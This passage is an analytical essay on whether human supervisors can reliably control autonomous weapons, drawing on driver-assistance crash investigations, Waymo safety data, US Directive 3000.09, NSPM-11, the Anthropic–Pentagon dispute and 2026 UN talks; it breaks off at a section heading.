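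In March 2018 another Tesla steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a concrete barrier at about 71 miles an hour. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him. In both cases the board criticized a check that measured force on the steering wheel, which is poor evidence of whether someone is watching the road.

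The same month, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This case is closer to supervising a weapon than the Tesla crashes are, because the person in the driver's seat was an employee whose job was to supervise the machine. According to the NTSB, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never correctly predicted her path.

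The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms, and had switched off the carmaker's automatic emergency braking. The car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. The supervisor had been looking at her phone for about a third of the trip, and looked up roughly a second before impact.

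A supervisor watching the road could probably have avoided the crash, but the alert came too late to allow a veto. Uber's managers could have reviewed video of supervisors at work but rarely did. The NTSB blamed the crash primarily on the supervisor's distraction and listed the company's weak oversight as a contributing cause.

Later systems did not solve the problem. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports the board's findings on the Texas crash and another in Philadelphia, where a Ford with BlueCruise hit two stationary vehicles. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and using a phone, so that crash is weak evidence about ordinary inattention. Ford noted that the investigation found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise, but this does little to defend a supervised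 system if the equipment can work as designed while nobody brakes.

### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and the regulator

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an Autopilot investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can press carmakers to recall vehicles. The investigation covered nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot's design didn't keep drivers engaged.

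When NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024, it published figures on how long the hazard had been visible before 109 crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it for at least 5 seconds, and in 19 of those for at least 10. A longer veto window would not have prevented most of these crashes, because the drivers didn't use the time they already had.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver. A driver who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to automatic steering. The update came with no training, only written notes that drivers could skip, and drivers could opt out of some of the safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update worked.

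The newer cases involve FSD, which handles city streets as well as highways. NHTSA began one investigation in October 2024, after a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* explains that FSD relies on cameras, and that software is supposed to warn the driver when fog, glare or dust blinds the cameras. NHTSA found evidence that the software can miss the problem or warn too late. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation, which now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA had examined nine crashes, but nearly all of the 55 documents on its investigation page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

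A separate investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that the investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles and 62 complaints. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. Regulators say many drivers got no warning before the car behaved erratically. Both can be true, and if they are, the driver has to anticipate errors such as running a red light without a warning from the car.

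In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In October, Lambert reported that a Tesla had crossed a highway median and killed a man (2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in redacted federal records (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). These records list the software as "engaged", which doesn't mean that it caused the crash, and without the redacted details outsiders can't tell what the driver had time to do.

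Human override can also cause harm, because a system that always lets a person override it will do so even when the person is making a mistake. In one widely reported case, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the board's finding that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

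### Insurance data and attention monitoring

If supervision worked well, cars with driver assistance that also steers should have fewer crashes than cars without it, but insurers have not found that benefit. IIHS research compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. In BMW and Mini vehicles, forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking were associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. With adaptive cruise control added, the reduction was 25%. BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, which also steers, brought no statistically significant further reduction. Nissan's equivalent showed no added benefit either.

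Insurance claims don't record whether a system was on during a crash, so crashes on other roads could hide a modest benefit on highways. The data don't prove that automatic steering causes harm. The comparison with emergency braking is still useful. A driver using automatic steering is supposed to catch the machine's errors, whereas emergency braking leaves the person driving and catches some of their errors. Insurers can measure a benefit only from emergency braking. Arkin's ethical governor resembles emergency braking because it can block an operator's shot.

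Carmakers have tried to improve drivers' supervision by monitoring them with cameras and wheel sensors and alerting them with alarms. To earn a top IIHS rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and slow the car to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024) reports that of the first 14 systems tested, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* lists systems in the Tesla Model 3 and the Mustang Mach-E among those rated poor.

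Driver monitoring does get drivers to look back at the road and return their hands to the wheel. But in an IIHS study, 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot in a month triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They learned to respond before the alarms escalated, and some then went straight back to what they had been doing. In the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that Ford's monitoring system had missed glances away from the road.

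*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) shows that drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. The researchers had explained the system's limits to them, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the car headed for an obstacle, either a stationary vehicle or a large bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit it while looking straight at it, so a camera that checks an operator's gaze would have rated all 21 as attentive. They had seen the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

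### Who makes the comparison, and why

In a CSET brief, Kahn and colleagues use Tesla, airliners and air defence to illustrate three different influences on automation bias. The Tesla case shows the influence of what users bring with them, such as too much confidence after a little experience. The comparison of Airbus and Boeing shows the influence of design. Airbus builds in hard limits that stop a pilot from exceeding safe flight, while Boeing traditionally leaves the final decision to the pilot. The comparison of Patriot and Aegis shows the influence of organisations, because the Army and Navy used systems with very similar automatic modes but differed in how far they encouraged crews to trust them.

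The scheme helps sort remedies, since retraining drivers won't fix a bad display and a better display won't fix a bad standing order. It can't show which influence matters most, because the cases differ in almost every respect. The brief's account of the Vincennes also conflicts with the official record on what Aegis had identified.

Breaking Defense attributes the Patriot, Tesla and Airbus cases to the same problem, that people couldn't switch quickly enough from watching a computer to directing it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) uses a car to show what designers of military systems should avoid. If the car suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to the driver, the driver never really had control, even if the designers say otherwise.

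Others use cars to argue for less supervision. The subtitle of Schneider's interview with Horowitz suggests that an armed robot compares to an artillery shell as a Waymo taxi compares to a human driver. Horowitz judges an autonomous weapon by whether it is at least as good as the weapons armies already use. Nobody can steer or recall an ordinary shell once it is fired, so it might be fairer to compare an autonomous weapon with that shell than with an ideal soldier who examines every target.

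Driverless taxis also suggest that removing a supervisor can be safer than relying on one. Waymo's chief executive said in 2017 that the company had dropped a supervised highway system after cameras caught employees napping at the wheel. It worked instead on cars that needed no driver. By mid-2025 these cars had covered nearly 100 million miles. They had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on the same roads, and 80% fewer with any injury, according to an analysis in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reaches a similar figure over 127 million miles, though it concedes that some of the analysis comes only from Waymo's own researchers.

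These figures compare Waymo's cars with people who drive for themselves, not with the same cars under supervision. Waymo also removed the driver only after years of testing, and it limits where the cars go. Tesla is now trying a similar step, and on 3 September 2026 it put a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified them (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Removing the supervisor does not by itself show that a company was ready to do so.

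### Four premises of the comparison

The comparison with drivers assumes that long, reliable operation lowers attention. This fits air defence, where crews can watch for months without seeing a real missile. It fits the checkpoint poorly, because 49 of the robot's 68 flags each month are wrong, and an operator who sees that many mistakes may become cynical instead of complacent. But an army would not keep such a robot unchanged for long, and as engineers reduce the false flags, the operator's job becomes more like the driver's.

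It also assumes that the person has only seconds to react. Staff planning an attack on a building for the next day have hours, so evidence about takeover times doesn't apply to them. In urgent engagements, the difference from driving weakens the case for the weapon, because the checkpoint operator has to work out who is in the pickup, while a driver only has to recognise that something solid is ahead. The regulator's 59 crashes are also relevant to slow decisions, because they show that people can waste the time they have, as staff do when they spend a day approving target lists without opening the intelligence files.

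Legal responsibility has not been enough to keep drivers alert. Tesla drivers know that the law treats them as the driver, and the Uber supervisor later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Military operators also stay legally responsible, and this may well affect them more, because soldiers are under stricter discipline and officers can inspect their posts. But responsibility can't give an operator a better view or more time. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for useful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and that brittle or opaque software is a design problem, not an operator problem. If so, threatening operators with punishment mostly shifts the blame for design problems onto them.

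The last premise is that people can measure performance at scale, and this is where cars and weapons differ most. Measuring it is hard even on the road. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Waymo's 127 million miles are enough to compare serious injuries, which are more common, but not deaths. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

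An army would need about 300 engagements without a wrongful one to show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are wrongful. Even if all 11 of Patriot's engagements in 2003 had been correct, that record would have been compatible with a true error rate as high as 24%.

Armies could narrow the gap as carmakers do, by running the software without letting it act. The checkpoint robot could flag vehicles for a year with its gun locked, while soldiers at the barrier record what each one was. This trial would give a good estimate of how often the robot flags farmers. It would provide much less evidence about attackers, because few would come during the trial, and attackers might behave differently once they learned that the gun was live.

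### Differences that weaken the comparison, and some that don't

An enemy studies a weapon and changes tactics to defeat it, whereas fog doesn't adapt to the weaknesses of Tesla's cameras. A driver-assistance system's good safety record last year is therefore decent evidence of how safe it will be next year, but a weapon's battlefield record is much weaker evidence. Van Diggelen and colleagues list the adversary first among the factors that set military work apart. An army can have its own teams attack the system before the enemy does, though they will find only the tricks they think of. The presence of an enemy is a good reason to distrust a reassuring record but no reason to dismiss a bad one, since a supervisor who misses accidental errors will hardly do better against deliberate deception.

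Before a shot, many weapons have a better safe state than a car does. The robot at the checkpoint can hold fire instantly by locking its gun, but a car that stops in its lane becomes the sort of obstacle that the two Fords hit. Designers of such weapons therefore have less excuse for making fire the default. People often point out that a car can pull over and a weapon can't, which is true of a missile after launch and of a ship that has to shoot or be hit.

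A driver can see a truck through the windscreen when the software misses it, but a remote operator may have only the picture that the model has already misread. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a recent case in which American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error. The forces had a report about the cargo but could not see it themselves. Some operators do have a second source, such as the soldiers at the barrier. For those who don't, the evidence from cars overstates what a supervisor can catch.

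Both Ford drivers shared some of the danger because they were in the cars, but this did not keep them watching the road. They had minor injuries, and the three people who died were all in other vehicles. An operator's safety in a bunker may therefore explain less about inattention than critics suppose. Safety could even help, because an operator who isn't afraid of being killed can wait for another look. The operator's distance may still make it easier to accept a stranger's death, but crash data can't show whether it does.

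Training seems the best reason to expect soldiers to do better than drivers. Drivers often learn what their car can do by trying it, or from the notes that come with an overnight update, and they take no test. Airline pilots are a fairer comparison because they are trained. CSET's brief describes two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people after Boeing introduced flight-control software it hadn't explained well to pilots. The pilots didn't respond as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis. In 2009, the crew of an Air France Airbus failed to recognise a stall amid many warnings after the autopilot had shut off.

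Aviation is nevertheless extremely safe, so training and good design must help a good deal. But pilots usually have a colleague beside them and some altitude in which to recover, and few air defence crews have trained for their own system's errors as thoroughly as pilots train for engine failures. The Uber supervisor was also a trained employee, so training is not always enough.

Finally, counting deaths doesn't measure a weapon's errors, because a weapon that kills someone may have worked as intended, whereas a car that hits someone has failed. Police and insurers find out what happened after a crash, but often nobody investigates an engagement, and it is hard to tell from a body whether the dead man was an attacker or a farmer.

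This also complicates Horowitz's test. A robot that makes fewer mistakes per engagement than artillery could still kill more civilians overall if commanders used it where they would never have fired a shell. Sceptics of driverless taxis raise a similar point, and *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* notes that safer individual trips don't necessarily mean fewer deaths on American roads. Commanders do decide how often to use a weapon, and a better weapon remains better for any given attack, but the case for the weapon then depends on commanders' restraint, which engineers can't build into it.

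### Findings that carry over to weapons

The failures of supervision in cars apply to weapons more than the successes of driverless taxis do. A person supervising a weapon can lose attention, get a warning too late, or watch an error unfold while expecting the machine to correct it. Training, short shifts and a second crew member may reduce these problems, but nothing about war removes them. Waymo's record depends on enormous mileage, familiar streets and counted crashes. Hardly any weapon is used that much, in such familiar settings, with its errors counted, except possibly interceptors that shoot down large numbers of drones.

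Numbers from driving studies don't transfer to weapons. Armies should not use 2.7 seconds from a driving simulator to set the veto window for a gun. They should make their own measurements with operators who have used the system for weeks, and should leave out the alarm in some trials.

Designers can also stop relying on supervisors whom nobody has tested. Suppose a safety analysis assumes that operators will stop 90% of a robot's wrongful shots. If they fail to stop 28% of those shots, just as 28% of the test-track drivers failed to avoid the obstacle, the robot will fire almost three times as many wrongful shots as the analysis predicted. The army may have used that prediction to approve the weapon, choose its threshold and set its default to fire.

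## What governments require of human control

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy doesn't set a minimum share of wrongful shots that operators must be able to stop.

The Department of Defense doesn't define "appropriate" human judgment in the directive's glossary. The directive requires judgment over the use of force in general, not over each engagement, and a commander's judgment may count as well as an operator's. A commander who studies a road, sends the robot there for two hours and limits it to one type of vehicle has exercised some judgment before a vehicle appears. Whether that is enough depends on the weapon, the target and the place. This is a sensible reason to avoid a fixed rule,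 but it also makes violations hard to prove.

### Design, testing and training

The directive's other requirements are more concrete. The services must test a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, such as an enemy who takes the roof rack off a truck bomb. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area must still stop or ask for more input, as the 2012 rule required. Once a weapon is in service, someone has to watch for changes in its surroundings that call for new tests. At the checkpoint, the army would have to notice how dust affects the scores.

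The department describes the error it will tolerate only in general terms, without giving a number. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than never firing. The officials who approve a weapon therefore have to decide how many unintended engagements, such as attacks on civilians, are acceptable.

The screen and controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. They must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Such a display might have helped the Patriot tactical director who ordered launchers to "ready" while the batteries were in automatic mode.

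However, the directive doesn't require a display of the model's confidence or a second source of evidence, and it sets no minimum veto window. The definition of a supervised weapon partly makes up for this by requiring that operators be able to stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable. A robot with a 10-second veto window would not meet this requirement if its operators needed 13 seconds, but testers would discover this only if they timed the operators as well as the stop button.

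The services must also certify that operators have trained on the system, and must review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits. But the directive doesn't require anyone to measure how many false markings trained operators catch.

One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, requires engineers to build in the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This principle comes closest to a general duty to provide a veto, but it doesn't specify who must be able to disengage or deactivate a system, or how quickly. A missile that shut itself down after losing its target might comply.

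### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

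At the first review, officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also check for testing plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second, the services must have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training work as promised. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures can require a new review. An approved robot might well need one if engineers retrained its model and the army moved it from a desert road to a city.

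The department exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against urgent or massed attacks, and engage only *materiel*, which roughly means equipment as opposed to people
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
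- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

These weapons must still meet the standard of human judgment and go through testing and legal review. The exemptions give armies a reason to require operator approval, because a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected can avoid the senior review.

The checkpoint robot is exempt from review while it can fire only after approval. If engineers add a supervised mode, the robot needs a review even if the army plans to use that mode rarely. The army could argue for an exemption on the grounds that a truck bomb is materiel and its approach is an urgent attack on a base, but that argument would be weak for a machine gun, which stops a truck largely by hitting the driver.

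Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the second exemption, even though Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended targets, not on how often it misidentifies other objects as those targets.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the standard of human judgment. The Pentagon is also trying to speed up other approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on reforming the lengthy processes for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Many of those weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway if they defended a staffed base and an operator supervised them.

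The directive also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, which leaves a gap for targeting software. Maven doesn't fire weapons, so the department could reasonably treat it as outside the directive. The directive's requirements for interfaces and training would then not cover the screen on which someone approved the school in Minab as a target.

### A human in the loop for nuclear weapons only

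As Horowitz notes, Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop. It also doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. If the senior officials approve, the services may field a munition that chooses its own target with no link to an operator.

Pentagon statements can give the opposite impression. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official claims that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The phrase isn't in the directive, and the claim holds only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop, which would put a human in the loop for almost every weapon.

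Other documents make an exception for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the department committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This requires human approval, and the word "informing" extends the requirement to the warning stage, where Stanislav Petrov worked in 1983. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress also made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such decisions.

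### The doctrine and the overdue directive

In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the April 2026 targeting doctrine foresees AI starting actions under "human monitoring". According to Bloomberg's account in NDTV, the chapter also warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

"Monitoring" is weaker than supervision with a veto, because a person can monitor an attack without being able to stop it. The doctrine does acknowledge the danger of relying too heavily on AI output. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply any, and it holds commanders responsible regardless of which automated tools their staff use.

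The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop also said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That statement can be true today even if the doctrine foresees something else later. But it is consistent with the Phalanx gun's automatic mode only if the official doesn't count the gun's software as AI.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order on military and intelligence uses of AI, requires the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June.

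NSPM-11 requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take "corrective action as needed". This requirement resembles supervision more than approval. It doesn't guarantee a working veto, because an army could meet it by retraining a checkpoint robot after the robot had shot a farmer.

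The public text of NSPM-11 refers once to "appropriate human oversight", in a criticism of America's competitors, and doesn't mention human judgment. The new directive is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. A classified annex was due within the same 90 days, so some of the limits may never become public. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties, but that complaint isn't about control over weapons.

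The 90 days ended on 3 September. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays a Washington Post report on UN talks held that month, describes American officials as still revising the directive. By early December 2026, there had been no report that the department had issued a new version, so as far as the public record shows, the 2023 text remains in force.

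On 30 September, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon planned to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's target date for first operations is 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. The mission wording that Vincent quotes doesn't mention human judgment, though the command would have to follow whichever version of the directive is in force.

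### What Congress may write into law

The department can change its own directive without a vote, but a statute would be harder to change. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's version of the defence authorisation bill for 2027, which had not yet reached the floor, would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would also forbid it to use AI to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

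The second ban applies the directive's standard to planning as well as weapons, so it could cover software such as Maven and close part of the directive's gap. But the bill doesn't specify what the judgment must involve. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name might meet the standard, so the June version of the bill doesn't clearly require either approval of each attack or a working veto.

The same bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. The department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and give Congress details of its AI safety testing. These duties may matter more than the phrase about judgment, because outsiders need incident records to find out how often supervision fails.

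Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about a revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still saw a chance for Congress to require by law that humans decide on the use of force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on this technology may be out of date in six months. His warning is a reason to avoid writing technical detail into a statute, but not a reason to avoid requiring reports of what went wrong.

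### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which supplies Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks, has asked for a stricter rule than the directive contains. According to NDTV, the company fell out with the department because it insisted that its technology isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. This would require in-the-loop approval. Anthropic bases this demand on the current quality of the models, and Amodei wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

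The company's other red line was the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. But it objected to a supplier setting the limits and wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Under the 2023 directive, those uses can include an autonomous weapon that has passed the required reviews.

By the Pentagon's account of its current practice, it and Anthropic barely disagreed about how soldiers should use Claude today, and their dispute was over who should decide how soldiers may use it in the future. Both sides have a good argument. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, but commanders answer for the outcome and can't have a supplier withdraw a tool during a battle.

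At the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither court was deciding how much human control a weapon needs.

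NSPM-11 supports the Pentagon's position on who decides, although it names no company. Agencies must ensure that no commercial entity can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier can still decline to sell, but it would find it much harder to use the product itself to enforce a requirement for human approval.

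### Britain, China and the Red Cross

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this could mean, for example, real-time supervision by a person or limits on the system's operation that people set beforehand. Britain has also said it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But a munition that a crew restricts to one hour and one stretch of sea could count as having human involvement, even if nobody could call it back.

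China separates unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. In a working paper for the UN talks, also from 2022, it gave unacceptable weapons five features:

- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control during the whole task
- nobody can end the attack once it has started
- they kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets
- they learn through contact with their surroundings and develop beyond what humans expect

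If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, as the paper suggests, hardly any weapon qualifies. An army has no use for a machine that kills regardless of target, and adding a stop button would take a weapon out of the category. The paper's description of acceptable weapons is more useful. They must stay under human control, and humans must be able to suspend them at any time. Read literally, this is a stronger demand for a veto than anything in Directive 3000.09, and a drone that had lost its link would not meet it. That drone might not count as unacceptable either, so the paper leaves many weapons in neither category.

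The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war but isn't a government, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). It would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area and length of operation, and would require an effective way to deactivate them.

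The proposed ban on targeting people amounts to requiring approval. The checkpoint robot could fire on a man only if a person had chosen him as the target and ordered the shot. Software that only helped steer the robot or hold the aim would remain lawful. The pickup is harder to classify because the robot's target is formally a vehicle. The ban would offer weak protection if an army could avoid it by describing every occupied car as an object.

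For attacks on objects, the Red Cross asks for something close to a working veto, plus limits set in advance. The word "effective" in this requirement is hard to interpret because jamming can cut the operator's contact with the drone. If the operator must be able to send a stop command throughout the flight, the rule excludes most drones that attack after losing contact, but it excludes few of them if a timer that switches off the warhead is enough.

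| Text | Must a person approve each attack? | Must a person be able to stop the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | Only if it is in the supervised class |
| US nuclear policy | Yes | Not addressed separately |
| Targeting doctrine (2026), on future systems | No | Unclear; it refers to "monitoring" |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | No | People must be able to correct it, with no time limit |
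| Senate bill (June 2026), on planning attacks | No | No |
| Britain (2022) | No | No, if people set suitable limits beforehand |
| China (2022), acceptable weapons | No | Yes |
| Red Cross proposal | In effect, for attacks on people | Yes, for other autonomous weapons |

### The UN talks and the November conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of possible rules. Earlier drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which, like the British wording, doesn't by itself require approval or a veto.

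Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also relays the Washington Post, reports that a more specific clause in the draft required a person to check certain military targets identified by AI before an attack. This would have been a form of in-the-loop approval. American and Russian diplomats had the clause deleted in early September, along with requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that users consider ethics.

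Adevărul reports that the United States and Russia, with around ten lawyers each, pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day of the talks, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up. The UN had switched off its cameras and asked campaigners to leave the room. The account comes from people familiar with the talks, and neither the State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry gave the Post its version of events.

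The experts then reached consensus on a text setting out the elements of a possible instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). That question went to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the conference to open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

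The compromise gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The Swiss ambassador who presided expects the work to settle which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The conference itself prohibited nothing and did not require human approval or a veto.

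Reactions differed over how much this achieved. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the mandate a "significant achievement" and notes that a binding treaty is still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution a month earlier. Procedure mostly explains why this support did not produce a mandate for negotiations in Geneva, since the General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority but the convention requires consensus.

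States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did when talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s. The resulting Ottawa Convention doesn't bind the United States, which never ratified it, though over time the country stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would similarly bind few of the armies furthest along in building them. It could still require its members to keep human approval or a veto, and manufacturers that wanted to sell to them would have to build in those controls.

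## Does every attack need a person's approval?

American policy lets senior officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets. People who think that a person should approve every attack often argue from the law of war, roughly as follows:

1. A lawful attack requires judgments of distinction, proportionality and precaution.
2. Only a person can make these judgments and answer for them.
3. The judgments depend on the circumstances at the time of the attack.
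4. A person must therefore decide on each attack.

The 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions set out three legal rules for attacks. *Distinction* means attackers may aim at fighters and military objects but never at civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precaution* requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

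At the checkpoint, distinction depends on whether the white pickup belongs to an attacker or a farmer. If it is an attacker's, the operator still has to weigh the benefit of stopping it against the danger to the family car thirty metres behind. Precaution might mean asking the soldiers at the barrier what they can see, or firing a warning shot.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that these rules bind the people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use, but they disagree about the other steps. The claim that only a person can judge and answer for an attack combines a claim about judgment with one about accountability. A machine that distinguished farmers from attackers better than any soldier would refute the first but not the second, because a machine can't stand trial.

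### Can a machine make the judgment?

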